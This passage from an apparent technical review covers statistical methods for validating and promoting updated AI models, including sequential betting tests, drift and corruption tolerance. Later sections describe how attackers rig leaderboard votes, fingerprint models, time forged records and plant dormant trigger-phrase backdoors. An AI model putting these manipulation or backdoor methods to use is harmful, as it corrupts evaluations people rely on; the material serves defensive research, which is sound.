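*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes *continual validation* for this case. Before installing a revised procedure, the developer freezes it and simulates new experiments in which the tested feature has no effect, so that every launch is an error. The simulations cover various *null scenarios*, such as correlated metrics or revenue that comes largely from a few big spenders. The developer counts the false launches in each scenario and calculates an upper confidence bound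 on the error rate. The developer installs the revision only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The allowance for a mistaken approval shrinks with each revision. For revision r it is

δ_r = 6(δ − δ₀)/(π²r²)

where δ is the total lifetime risk, here 0.5%, and δ₀ is 0.1%, set aside for errors in a reference analysis. The first revision gets 0.24% and the tenth 0.0024%. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances add up to δ − δ₀. The theorem then follows from the union bound. The probability of ever installing a procedure whose error rate exceeds 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%, however many revisions there are and whoever proposes them. As with guardrails, the developer need not divide the allowance among scenarios, because a revision must pass in all of them.

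The 4.52% limit allows for validation mistakes. In a tested scenario, the chance of a false launch is at most 0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452), or about 5%. This 5% limit applies to each experiment, so a developer who wants to limit the total number of false launches needs a separate error budget.

Each revision must be validated on new simulations. A revision that copied the reference analysis on every stored dataset and launched on everything else would pass a validation on the stored data, but it would be wrong on essentially every new experiment in which the feature had no effect. New simulations take a lot of computing. For a procedure with a true error rate of 3.5%, Sun and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient number of about 23,000 datasets per scenario for the first revision and 39,000 for the tenth (with 50 scenarios and a 90% chance of approval). If the agent always follows one of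 a fixed set of analysis paths, the developer can instead validate a rule that launches whenever any path would. This validation requires no calls to the language model and still holds if the developer later changes the model but keeps the same paths.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on an agent built on GrowthBook, an open-source platform for A/B tests. Each simulated experiment ran for 14 days and measured whether a feature increased the share of users who made a purchase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one revision in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each installation rule 20 times. The last column compares power with that of an ideal rule, which installs a revision only if it is valid and increases power.

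| Rule for installing revisions | Runs with an error rate above 5% | Highest error rate | Share of ideal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install everything | 60% | 18.3% | – |
| Install if power improves | 95% | 81.7% | – |
| Validate on stored simulations | 0% | at most 4.52% | 98% |
| Choose from a menu fixed in advance | 0% | at most 5% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 4.4% | 96% |

Selecting procedures only for higher power was the most dangerous rule, because a procedure that launches more often will launch more useless features along with the good ones. In one run, the language model proposed checking the results every day, which raised the error rate to 17%, and continual validation rejected the change. It then proposed allowing early launches only for very small p-values, with an adjusted threshold on day 14, much like a group-sequential test. The final procedure had an error rate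 of 4.3% and a power of 21%, so it would still miss about four out of five useful features in the simulations.

Stored simulations did equally well here because they happened to cover every scenario in which a revision was harmful. They did worse in a second example, where an agent judged whether two drug products deliver the active substance to the body in the same way. In four of 20 runs, validation on stored simulations installed a procedure with an error rate above 5%. Continual validation never did, and it kept 82% of the ideal power.

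The guarantee applies only to the scenarios the developer simulates, and it assumes that real data follow the same distributions. It also holds only if the agent is run once per experiment, since rerunning it until it recommends a launch can raise the error rate. In the drug example, the researchers also checked the installed procedures in 690 scenarios outside the validation set. The error rate exceeded 5% in at most 24 scenarios and reached 5.8%. In all of those scenarios, a volunteer's chance of dropping out depended on their own results, much as users may leave a service when the model works poorly for them.

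## Users and conditions that change during the test

Fresh data can still lead to a bad promotion if the users who supply them differ from those who arrive later. Suppose a candidate wins 56% of discordant pairs on weekdays, when most requests come from people at work, but only 30% at weekends, when hobbyists ask for other things. If traffic is the same every day, the candidate wins (5 × 56% + 2 × 30%)/7, or 48.6%, of discordant pairs over a full week, which makes it slightly worse than the incumbent.

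If the test starts on a Monday with λ = 0.1, the wealth reaches 20 after about 430 pairs. At the earlier rate of 900 discordant pairs every five hours, the developer would promote the candidate in under two and a half hours. If the test starts on a Saturday, the wealth falls almost to zero over the weekend and does not recover over the next five weekdays.

### Three claims about the candidate

The betting test's null hypothesis is that the candidate is never more likely to win a pair than to lose it. That was false on Monday, so the Monday promotion was not a Type I error. The developer's mistake was to assume that the candidate would stay better after Monday.

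*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes two claims that a leaderboard of AI models can support. The *edge claim* is that one model was favoured over another at some moment. The *lead claim* is that it has been favoured on average so far. Promoting a candidate model depends on a third claim, about the future. In the table, p is the candidate's chance of winning a given discordant pair, given everything that happened before it.

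| Claim | Null hypothesis | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Better at some moment | p is at most ½ at every pair | Any valid betting test |
| Better on average so far | The average of p up to now is at most ½ | A test with a fixed stake, read at its current wealth |
| Better from now on | The average of p over future pairs is at most ½ | Past results plus an assumption about how conditions change |

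When the gambler varies the stake, a test of the first claim is no longer a test of the second. A gambler who notices the weekend losses and bets only on weekdays will grow richer every week, even though the candidate loses on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) warns against confusing the two claims when comparing forecasters, because a powerful test of the first null hypothesis will reject it even when the other forecaster is generally better.

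These claims also differ in how long they stay true. If the candidate was ever better, that remains true, so it is enough that the wealth once reached 20. But a lead can disappear, as it does at midday on Sunday in the weekday example, so to judge whether the candidate still leads, the developer has to use the current wealth, not an earlier peak.

### Testing the average so far

Khosravi and Huo test the lead claim with an exponential process. Let W be 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and choose a stake γ before the test starts. After t records, the evidence is

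Z = exp[γ × (sum of W − t/2) − γ²t/8]

The proof uses a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For any outcome W between 0 and 1 with mean p, the expected value of exp[γ(W − p)] is at most exp(γ²/8). Let M be the same formula with the sum of the true means in place of t/2. M cannot grow on average, however much p moves around. The two quantities are related by

Z = M × exp[γ × (sum of p − t/2)]

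If the candidate has not led on average so far, the last factor is at most 1, so Z is at most M. By Ville's inequality, M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So there is at most a 5% chance that Z is ever 20 or more at a time when the candidate has not led on average.

When every pair is a win or a loss, this guarantee barely lengthens the test. With γ = 0.2, a win multiplies Z by 1.0997 and a loss by 0.9003, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 in the betting test, and both tests need about 430 pairs at a 56% win rate. Ties lengthen the test much more, because each one lowers Z but leaves the betting wealth unchanged. If the versions disagree on only 6% of inputs and the developer feeds every input into the formula, the test needs about 116,000 inputs even with the best γ, instead of about 7,100. The developer should therefore count only the discordant pairs.

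Even a moderate share of ties can change a result. Khosravi and Huo applied both tests to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A third of the 7,190 votes between Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4 were ties. The betting test found Opus ahead, but the exponential test did not.

A betting test that keeps λ fixed has the same guarantee for the lead claim. Its expected multiplier, 1 + λ(2p − 1), is at most exp[λ(2p − 1)], because 1 + x never exceeds eˣ. When those exponents add up to zero or less, the argument above applies again. A mixture of fixed bets also has this guarantee, but a test that adjusts its bet in response to results does not.

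The advantage of the exponential form is that the developer can solve it for a lower bound on the average win rate so far:

observed win rate − γ/8 − ln(20)/(γt)

After Monday's 4,320 pairs, with 56% wins and γ = 0.2, the bound is 53.2%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives a process that replaces the worst-case allowance of γ²/8 with the variation seen in the data.

The exponential test would also have passed on Monday, and rightly, since the candidate was ahead then. Its evidence would fall below 20 at about 6 p.m. on Saturday. A test of the average so far corrects itself only after conditions have changed, and the correction takes longer the longer the candidate has been ahead.

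Khosravi and Huo measured this lag in 2,000 simulated runs. One model won 60% of its first 1,000 comparisons and 40% of the rest. By the time of the change, 99.85% of runs had passed the betting test. The median run took another 420 comparisons to drop below the threshold, and a third of runs were still above it after 500. A second test that began at the change never passed. A developer who knows the date of a change, such as a new pricing plan, can schedule a fresh test for that date. The date must not depend on the results, and the fresh test needs its own share of the error budget.

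### When the traffic split changes too

Most launches deliberately change the share of users on the candidate. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn raises traffic to a new version in four phases. Raising traffic too slowly wastes time, but rushing leads to poor decisions. Changing the split can also make the combined results misleading.

Suppose a million users arrive on each of two days. The candidate model gets 1% of them on the first day and 50% on the second, when success is rarer for everyone.

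| | Candidate: users | Candidate: success | Incumbent: users | Incumbent: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 2.3% | 990,000 | 2.0% |
| Day 2 | 500,000 | 1.2% | 500,000 | 1.0% |
| Both days pooled | 510,000 | 1.22% | 1,490,000 | 1.66% |

The candidate is better on both days but looks much worse in the pooled figures because nearly all of its users came on the bad day, while two-thirds of the incumbent's came on the good one. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. Collecting more data with the same splits would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

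The remedy is to use *concurrent controls*, comparing the candidate's users only with incumbent users from the same period. The candidate led by 0.3 percentage points on the first day and 0.2 on the second, an average of 0.25. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer if each outcome is divided by the share of users assigned to that model that day. The candidate's 230 successes on day one then count as 23,000, and its 6,000 on day two count as 12,000, for a rate of 1.75% over two million users, compared with 1.5% for the incumbent.

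This estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 points because half of its weight comes from day one, when only 10,000 users had the candidate model. Weighting each day by its precision lowers the standard error to 0.02 points, but almost all the weight then falls on day two and the estimate drops to 0.20. Precision weighting is better if the gain is about the same every day. If the gain varies, the developer should weight the days by their total traffic, which gives the average gain over all the users who arrived.

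This problem is harder to notice when software sets the split. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketer who tested a new message, B, against the existing message, A, using a *bandit*, an algorithm that shifts traffic towards whichever option seems to be doing better. After day 8, the algorithm sent most traffic to A because the overall averages were misleading, even though B had the higher average on most days. B then had too few users for a conventional significance test to find a difference.

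A developer can also divide traffic by hour, day or country. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (2021) gives a sequential method that compares versions within these groups, reallocates traffic as results come in, and limits the chance of a wrong recommendation at any stopping time. Paired inputs avoid the problem because each version runs on every input.

Concurrent controls do not help when the gain depends on the share of users who get the new version. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn experiment in which the measured effect shrank as that share grew. One possible reason is that users affect one another. If they do, the gain with 1% of users on the new version and the gain with half of them on it are different quantities, and averaging the two estimates neither. The paper offers statistical tests for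 this interference, one of which needs no further assumptions.

### Novelty effects and minimum durations

People sometimes respond to a change because it is new. They try an unfamiliar feature more often or enjoy a different tone for a few days, and then the effect fades. Other times, people who are used to the old version stumble at first and improve with practice.

A candidate might lower success by 0.5 points in the long run, while its novelty adds 2 points on a user's first day and then half as much each day as the day before. The net effect is +1.5 points on day one, +0.5 on day two, zero on day three and negative from then on. The average so far is slightly positive after a week, at +0.07 points, and falls to −0.21 after two weeks. Even a correct test of that average would favour the candidate for days after it had become worse.

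The developer can instead measure each user's outcomes over a later window, such as days 8 to 14 after that user first got the candidate, and compare them with those of control users who entered the experiment on the same date. To check whether novelty caused an early lead, the developer can add new users to both versions every day. If the candidate's lead on a given date is smaller among users who joined a week earlier than among new users, the novelty is probably wearing off. If the lead shrinks for both groups at the same time, conditions have probably changed for everybody.

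When data follow a weekly pattern, a test should run for one or more whole weeks. An anytime-valid test can be stopped on this schedule, and in the weekday example its wealth would be practically zero by Sunday night.

A developer on a five-hour cycle can avoid the week's wait by storing a random sample of last week's requests, keeping it out of training, and running both versions on it. A sample of 15,000 inputs takes five hours at the earlier rate and represents weekdays and weekends in the right proportions. However, the sample does not show how users will react to the new answers, so it cannot reveal a novelty effect. A developer who releases several versions a day can measure only the combined lasting effect of the whole series, by leaving a small random group of users on an old version for several weeks.

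### When the better model keeps changing

A minimum test duration works for cycles of known length. But sometimes the ranking of two models keeps reversing, and past results are then weak evidence of which will be better next.

Feng and colleagues tested this with their policy that limits the expected number of bad approvals. Their simulated models got better and worse in regular waves over 100 steps, and every proposed model was worse on average than the one in use. In one setting, all the models rose and fell together. In another, their waves were half a cycle apart, so proposals were sometimes better than the current model.

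| Setting | New models approved, on average | Final sensitivity: policy / never update | Average sensitivity: policy / never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 0.02 | 71.2% / 71.2% | 71.2% / 71.2% |
| Models rise and fall together | 0.02 | 65.1% / 65.2% | 71.2% / 71.2% |
| Models take turns being better | 0.82 | 63.3% / 77.3% | 68.7% / 71.2% |

The policy worked well when the models' performance rose and fell together, because an inferior proposal was inferior at every step. It failed when the models' good phases came at different times, because it approved proposals during their good phases and kept them through their bad ones. The final gap of 14 points overstates the loss, since the simulation happened to end when the original model was performing well. Over the whole run, the policy lost 2.5 points of sensitivity.

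Feng and colleagues point out that it is hard even to define a mistake when conditions change, because an approval that looks bad at one step may look very good at the next. They recommend checking that the ranking of models is fairly constant before using their policies. If performance varies but the ranking holds, their usual group-sequential test makes too many errors, so they suggest computing a separate p-value for each period and combining them with a method such as Fisher's product test.

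### Approving updates with an option to abstain

A later method drops the requirement that the ranking stay constant and instead limits how fast conditions can change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, assumes that no model's average loss can exceed its average over a recent period by more than a known amount, V. Within that limit, the changes can be as unfavorable to the policy as possible and can even depend on which models it has approved.

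The deployed system can also *abstain*, by passing a case to a human expert or ordering another test. Abstaining incurs a fixed loss, c, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the other losses. It is therefore a fallback that cannot get worse, unlike the incumbent, whose performance can drift.

The method runs several approval strategies at once. One always abstains, one approves every update, one approves updates that pass a statistical test, and one is built for hostile conditions. They start with equal weights. After each batch of labelled data, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The deployed system combines the strategies' choices using these weights, so strategies with repeatedly high losses soon have little influence.

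Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, Feng's proof gives the following limit for m strategies over T steps:

average loss ≤ L × [ηc + ln(m)/T] / [1 − exp(−ηL)]

Here L, the largest possible loss in one step, is c plus V plus a small margin. The loss cannot be larger because the strategies may use only models whose recent loss looks close to c or lower, and V limits how much worse those models can become. With no limit on the changes, L is 1, and the formula becomes a standard result for combining forecasts.

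With ten strategies, 50 steps and c = 0.15, the standard result guarantees an average loss of at most 0.30, twice the loss from always abstaining. If V is twice c, Feng's version gives the same guarantee with a learning rate nearly three times as high, so the system can approve good updates much sooner. In the simulations, Feng aimed for a limit of 1.6 times c. This limit protects against very high average loss, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that each update is an improvement.

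The simulations covered four conditions over 50 steps. The testing strategy did well when the population was stable but badly when the population changed whenever the strategy approved a model. The strategy built for hostile conditions did the reverse. A version of Feng's method with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four conditions. It abstained more often when approvals kept going wrong and less often when the population was stable.

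On real data, Feng's method performed well but was not the best. One experiment predicted deaths in hospital from the records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients between 2009 and 2019, with a new model every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while Feng's method and repeated testing both averaged about 0.08. In another experiment, models predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. The original model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and repeated testing did slightly better than Feng's method. The extra loss in both experiments was the tradeoff for protection against a worse result, since nobody knew beforehand which simple strategy would do best.

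The method tracks a single metric and needs correct labels for a representative sample at every step. It also needs a value for V. In the weekday example, a developer who estimated V from Monday to Friday would set it far too low for Saturday. For a coding agent, abstaining might mean asking the user to make a risky edit by hand. The penalty for abstaining is harder to set in advance in that case than when a specialist reads a scan instead.

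### Why detecting drift does not justify an update

Many systems retrain when a monitor detects *drift*, a change in the distribution of incoming data, and then install the new model automatically. But an alarm shows only that the data have changed. The current model may still handle the new data well, and the retrained model may be worse.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied this in software that classifies network traffic as harmless or as an attack. For each of 250 alarms, they recorded how strongly the monitor had reacted, the incumbent's accuracy over the previous five batches, and how much better or worse the retrained model did over the next five. The strength of the alarm had almost no correlation with the later gain (−0.01 to +0.05 across three datasets). The incumbent's recent accuracy had a strong negative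 correlation with the gain (−0.67 to −0.70), so retraining helped most where the incumbent had been doing badly. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a weak incumbent leaves more room for improvement.

These alarms came from an early version of the experiment that put the retrained models at a disadvantage by making them use the incumbent's data preprocessing. On one dataset with drift, installing every retrained model in this version lowered accuracy by 5.0 points compared with never updating. When each model had its own preprocessing, the same policy raised accuracy by 1.0 point. (Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on attacks and on harmless traffic.)

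The amount of training data also mattered. Without drift, models retrained on 512 examples of each class lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points compared with an incumbent trained on 2,000, while models retrained on 2,000 did about as well as the incumbent. Testing each candidate on 32 labelled examples helped when the candidates had less training data than the incumbent, but had no measurable benefit on average when they had the same amount. A developer whose candidates keep failing should therefore check how they are trained before concluding that updates are harmful.

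A cautious rule can lose most of the available gain when the incumbent has stopped working. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed 13 streams of traffic in their original order, and installing every update did at least as well as never updating in all of them. In one replay, new kinds of attack reduced the incumbent's accuracy to 52%, barely better than guessing. Installing every update raised accuracy by 35 points, and the 32-example check kept 28 of them. A sequential test with a lifetime error budget kept only one point. On five such replays, it installed at most one update each and kept at most 9% of the available gain. On two replays where the incumbent still worked, the same test kept most of the gain or exceeded it.

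The sequential test keeps the incumbent model until there is strong evidence against it, which makes sense only while the incumbent is working acceptably. A developer can allow for this by setting a minimum accuracy in advance and using a looser significance level whenever the incumbent falls below it. A drift alarm is a good reason to label some recent data and check whether the incumbent is still above that minimum and whether the retrained model does better on current traffic.

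## Adversaries who choose when to act

Sometimes people change the traffic deliberately. A person who wants a candidate model promoted, or a fix blocked, can open accounts, follow the test's progress and add records when a few more will decide the result.

### What timing alone can do

Suppose the developer runs both versions on each request and scores the answers itself. An attacker who can see the gambler's wealth waits until it reaches 15 for a useless candidate, then sends a flood of requests. If the candidate is no more likely to win than to lose on those requests, the chance of a false promotion is still at most one in 20, because the wealth reaches 15 at most one time in 15 and goes from there to 20 at most three times in four. The same limit holds for live users' reactions if they are genuine and the developer picks each version at random after the request arrives.

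Attackers can do more if they also choose what to ask. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) analyse an attacker who sees all past results and picks the distribution of the next one from a fixed set. Each hypothesis has its own set, and the test compares the two closest distributions, one from each set. If a useless candidate's win rate can be anywhere from 40% to 50%, and a good candidate's anywhere from 55% to 60%, the test compares 50% with 55%, and its error limits hold however the attacker moves within those ranges. The two sets must not overlap, but an attacker can break that condition by finding a kind of request on which a generally worse candidate wins 60% of the time. The test may then correctly find an advantage on the attacker's requests, but that advantage is of little use to other users.

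The guarantee fails outright when attackers can forge or alter outcomes. In a test based on user reactions, attackers supply some of the outcomes themselves, and the effect depends largely on whether they can tell which version answered. An account that approves of everything helps both versions equally. If such accounts supply a tenth of the reactions, a real gain of 0.6 points shrinks to 0.54, which reduces the test's power but does not favour a useless candidate. An attacker who recognises the candidate can approve its answers and complain about the incumbent's.

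Recognising a model can be easy. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected answers from 22 language models and trained simple classifiers on the words they used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers distinguished a target model from the rest more than 95% of the time. A new checkpoint may be harder to recognise, because successive checkpoints of one model probably resemble each other much more closely than rival companies' models do, and an attacker cannot collect the candidate's answers before the test begins. A visible difference, such as a new tool or a faster reply, would still identify the candidate.

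### The value of waiting

With λ = 0.1, an adversary needs 32 forged wins to raise the wealth from 1 to above 20, but only eight if the wealth is already 10.

Waiting doesn't make those eight forged wins more likely to get any one candidate promoted. They multiply the wealth by about 2.1, so they produce a promotion if the genuine results alone would at some point bring the wealth to 9.3. For a useless candidate, the chance of that is at most 11%, whether the attacker forges the wins at the start or at the best moment. In simulations by Khosravi and Huo, an ordinary betting test erred 32% of the time when a burst of 20 forged wins came at the start and 33% when it came at the best moment.

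An attacker who waits can forge fewer records. In a year with 1,750 useless candidates, forging eight wins at the start of every test would take 14,000 records. Forging wins only when a test's wealth reaches 9.3 would take about 1,500 records at most and lead to the same number of false promotions.

### Corruption tolerance

Khosravi and Huo give each result a *corruption tolerance*, the number of forged or altered records that the conclusion is guaranteed to withstand. They put no limit on how many records an attacker can corrupt and assume that the attacker sees every published tolerance. The guarantee depends on what the attacker knows when acting, so they distinguish three classes of attacker.

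| Attacker | Knowledge when acting | Example | Cost of one record at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Decides before the genuine outcome exists | A fake account that always favours the candidate | 0.095 nats |
| Value-dependent | Sees the genuine outcome and may then overwrite it | A dishonest rater | 0.201 nats |
| Offline | Sees all genuine outcomes, including future ones | Somebody who knows a whole test set in advance | 0.201 nats |

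The *effect* of a corrupted record is the most it can add to the logarithm of the wealth. A forged win adds ln(1 + λ). Changing a loss into a win replaces a factor of 1 − λ with 1 + λ, so it adds ln[(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)], about twice as much. These effects are finite only because the method caps the stake below the gambler's whole wealth. If the gambler staked everything, a single loss would reduce the wealth to zero, and an attacker who erased that loss would increase the logarithm by an infinite amount.

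The tolerance is the evidence left over after the ordinary threshold, divided by the cost:

tolerance = [ln(wealth) − ln(1/α)] / cost, rounded down

If the wealth is below 1/α, the method supports no claim. Suppose the candidate has won 2,750 of 5,000 genuine pairs, or 55%. With λ = 0.1, the logarithm of the wealth is 25.04, and a 5% test requires 3.00. The 22.05 nats above that threshold are enough to offset 231 forged records or 109 altered ones. The developer can state that the candidate had an advantage at some point in the test, unless more than 231 records were forged. The chance that such a statement is ever false during the test is at most 5%.

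We can see why this works for forged records by imagining a second gambler who makes the same bets but skips every forged record. If the candidate is useless, this gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Each forged record multiplies the real wealth by at most 1 + λ, so after N of them the real wealth is at most (1 + λ)ᴺ times the second gambler's. If the tolerance is at least N, reaching the threshold requires real wealth of at least 20 × (1 + λ)ᴺ, so the second gambler must have reached 20.

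This argument fails for altered records because an attacker who sees the outcomes will alter only losses. If the second gambler skipped those records, too many wins would remain and the game would no longer be fair. The second gambler must therefore bet on the original outcomes, which is why the penalty is higher. With a fixed stake, this gambler's wealth does not depend on what the attacker does, so the proof also covers an attacker who knows the future. It is an open question whether the proof extends to offline attackers when the stake adapts to the data.

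A developer who applied only the smaller penalty would be very vulnerable to altered records. Among useless pairs, about 20 genuine wins occur alongside the first 20 losses, so an attacker who flips those losses creates a run of about 40 wins. In simulations with 5,000 useless pairs and λ = 0.1, the method with the smaller penalty erred 37% of the time after 20 flips. With the larger penalty, the error rate stayed at about 5% or below.

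### How much any method could tolerate

Suppose the candidate has a 50% chance of winning each genuine pair, and an attacker forges wins that make up a tenth of all records. The candidate then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the records, and no statistical method could distinguish this log from a genuine one with 55% wins. So no method can withstand many more than 500 forged records in 5,000 here. If the attacker alters existing records instead, the limit is about 250, because changing 5% of the records from losses to wins also raises the win rate from 50% to 55%.

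Khosravi and Huo prove that their tolerance grows at nearly this maximum rate if the stake is small, the pairs are independent and there are no ties. But a small stake delays any conclusion, as the 55% example shows.

| Stake | Average pairs until wealth reaches 20 | Forged records withstood after 5,000 pairs | Forged records withstood after 50,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 600 | 231 | 2,595 |
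| λ = 0.02 | 1,660 | 303 | 4,394 |
| Approximate limit for any valid method | – | 500 | 5,000 |

A developer can split the starting wealth among several gamblers with different stakes, as long as the developer reduces each gambler's wealth by that gambler's own cost before adding up the total. Khosravi and Huo used 14 stakes. In their simulations with a 55% win rate, this test needed an average of 807 pairs to reach any conclusion, 2,462 to reach one that would withstand 100 forged records, and 3,879 to reach one that would withstand 100 altered records. At 900 discordant pairs per five-hour cycle, protection against 100 forged records takes nearly three cycles instead of one.

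The developer should choose the required tolerance for forged records before the test, like any other threshold. With the same evidence, a stricter significance level leaves less tolerance. At the 100th test of a lifetime error budget, where the wealth must reach 202,000, the 5,000 pairs with λ = 0.1 would withstand only 134 forged records. Choosing the best of several candidates also reduces the tolerance. Correcting for a choice among 27 candidates would lower it by about 35 forged records.

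### Why a fixed rate of corruption cannot describe a burst

Older robust tests assume that a known fraction of the data is bad. In 1965 Peter Huber modified Wald's test by limiting how much any one observation could change the likelihood ratio. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) develops anytime-valid tests from this idea. The developer sets a fraction ε in advance. At each step, an attacker who has seen all earlier data may shift the probabilities of the next outcome by up to ε.

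With ε = 1%, a useless candidate could appear to win 51% of its pairs, so the developer has to rule out a 51% win rate instead of 50%. If the true rate is 55%, that takes about 930 pairs with the best bet, compared with 600 to rule out 50%. To tell a 50% candidate from a 55% one, ε must be below 2.5%, because at 2.5% an attacker could make both appear to win 52.5% of the time.

In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) use the same assumption to estimate averages. Each observation, however extreme, can at most double or halve the gambler's wealth, and a deduction at every step includes 1.5ε for possible corruption. The resulting intervals cannot shrink to zero width. If the developer knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, then for some distributions any valid interval will probably stay at least σ√ε wide, however much data arrive. For response times with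 a standard deviation of two seconds and 1% corruption, that is 0.2 seconds.

None of these methods can model a burst of forged wins. When an attacker forges a win, the probability of a win at that step is 100%, which is 50 points above that of a fair coin. A test that allowed 50-point shifts at every step would treat every possible win rate as consistent with a useless candidate, so its chance of promoting any candidate, however good, could never exceed its permitted error probability. Setting ε to the average share of forged records doesn't solve the problem, because ε limits the shift at each step. If 20 of 5,000 records are forged wins, the average is 0.4%, but each forged win exceeds that limit when it arrives.

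Khosravi and Huo tested a simplified version of the per-step method on 5,000 useless pairs and gave it the correct average rate of corruption. It erred 27% of the time after a well-timed burst of 20 forged wins, and every time after a burst of 40. When the attacker scattered the forged wins at random, its error rate stayed at about 5% or below. The per-step method therefore suits steady, unplanned errors, such as those of an automated scorer that misjudges one answer in 100.

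### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence on rigging comes from simulations by Huang and colleagues, who added rigged votes to about 1.7 million real votes from Chatbot Arena's anonymous comparisons. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 rigged votes, and moving the 129th-ranked model up four places took 381. To cast those votes, the attacker had to enter 206,000 and 24,000 comparisons respectively, because most comparisons did not include the target model. An attacker would not need these extra comparisons in a developer's test, where every comparison includes the candidate.

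Rigged votes can change a model's rating even when they are cast on other models. Chatbot Arena calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two models also slightly shifts the others. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this to promote a target model with hundreds of rigged votes. In one simulation, adding about 27,000 ordinary votes moved a model up one place, while the rigging strategy moved it up 15. A developer with several candidates can avoid this weakness by testing each one directly against the incumbent instead of fitting a joint rating.

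Khosravi and Huo used 1.8 million Arena votes to compare their method with others. They took three pairs of closely matched models, with 6,089 to 6,470 votes each, and had a simulated attacker promote the slightly worse model. The table shows how often, on average, each method endorsed the false ranking across 1,000 replays per pair.

| Method | 100 forged votes in a burst | 400 forged votes in a burst | 100 altered votes |
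|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, recalculated during the test | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting test | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Test allowing a fixed rate of corruption | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| Tolerance with the cost for forged records | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Tolerance with the cost for altered records | 1% | 1% | 1% |

On the original votes, the tolerances varied widely. The lead of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model over its 8-billion-parameter version, based on 14,858 votes, could withstand 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 altered ones. Claude 3 Opus's lead over a version of GPT-4, based on 7,190 votes, could withstand only 11 forged ones. For the claim that a model had led on average so far, the large tolerances were 3–9% smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, which has only 500 software tasks, the method could not rank any of the six best models above another, even assuming no corruption. Differences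 between successive checkpoints are small and will often be more like these close contests than like the gap between the two Llama models.

All these attacks are simulated, because logs of real ones are not public. When Huang and colleagues published their study, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings, and the platform already had defences that the simulations left out. The experiments therefore show how many votes an attack would need, but not how often attacks happen.

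### Blocking a good update or forcing a rollback

Attackers may also want a good candidate to fail, for instance because it fixes a weakness they exploit. With λ = 0.1 and a true win rate of 55%, each forged loss cancels the evidence from about 21 genuine pairs. If each five-hour cycle has 900 genuine pairs, about 43 forged losses per cycle would stop the wealth from growing on average, however long the test lasted.

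In the Arena data, hiding a clear lead took about as many corrupted votes as faking one. Khosravi and Huo needed 1,986 forged losses, or 1,010 altered wins, to remove all support for the larger Llama model's lead. The evidence recovers if the attack stops, and Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected delay is proportional to the number of corrupted records. The developer can therefore treat a blocked test as delayed and keep it running.

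An early rejection rule makes it easier for an adversary to block a candidate. If the developer rejects a candidate when its wealth falls to 0.2, 16 forged losses at the start are enough, half the number of forged wins needed for a promotion. The developer can also add a tolerance to rejections, but withstanding 20 forged losses would require lowering the rejection threshold to 0.024. Rejecting a useless candidate would then take about 740 pairs on average instead of 320.

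A rule for undoing promotions has the same weakness. If the developer bets on the new version losing pairs, with λ = 0.1, and rolls it back when the wealth reaches 20, an attacker could force a rollback with 32 forged losses. Requiring the rule to tolerate 50 forged losses would prevent that, but if the new version really loses 55% of its pairs, the average time to detect this would rise from about three hours to more than eight. For serious harms, a rollback that is easy to trigger is usually the better choice, since the old version has a known record. The developer can then rerun both versions on stored requests, scored internally, before deciding whether to make the rollback permanent. An easy rollback is less reassuring when the old version has the flaw that the attacker wants restored.

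### Behaviour that stays dormant

An attacker who has influenced a candidate's training can wait until the test is over to act. The candidate might behave normally except when a request contains a particular phrase. Huang and colleagues note that a model's owner could plant such a hidden response to make the model recognisable in anonymous comparisons. If the model is trained on live traffic, outsiders may be able to plant one too.

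No statistical rule can detect a hidden behaviour in traffic that never triggers it. If two candidates give identical answers to every request in the test, but only one has a hidden response, their tests produce the same records, so any rule must have the same chance of promoting either candidate. Collecting more ordinary traffic, setting a stricter significance level or raising the corruption tolerance does not help, because every record is genuine.

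The usual bound on rare harms doesn't help either, because it holds only under the test's conditions, and after promotion an attacker can send the trigger a thousand times an hour. Before promotion, the developer's main defences are to restrict whose data can enter training and to test on requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Such testing works only if somebody thinks of a request close enough to the trigger.

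### Limits on accounts, delays and secrecy

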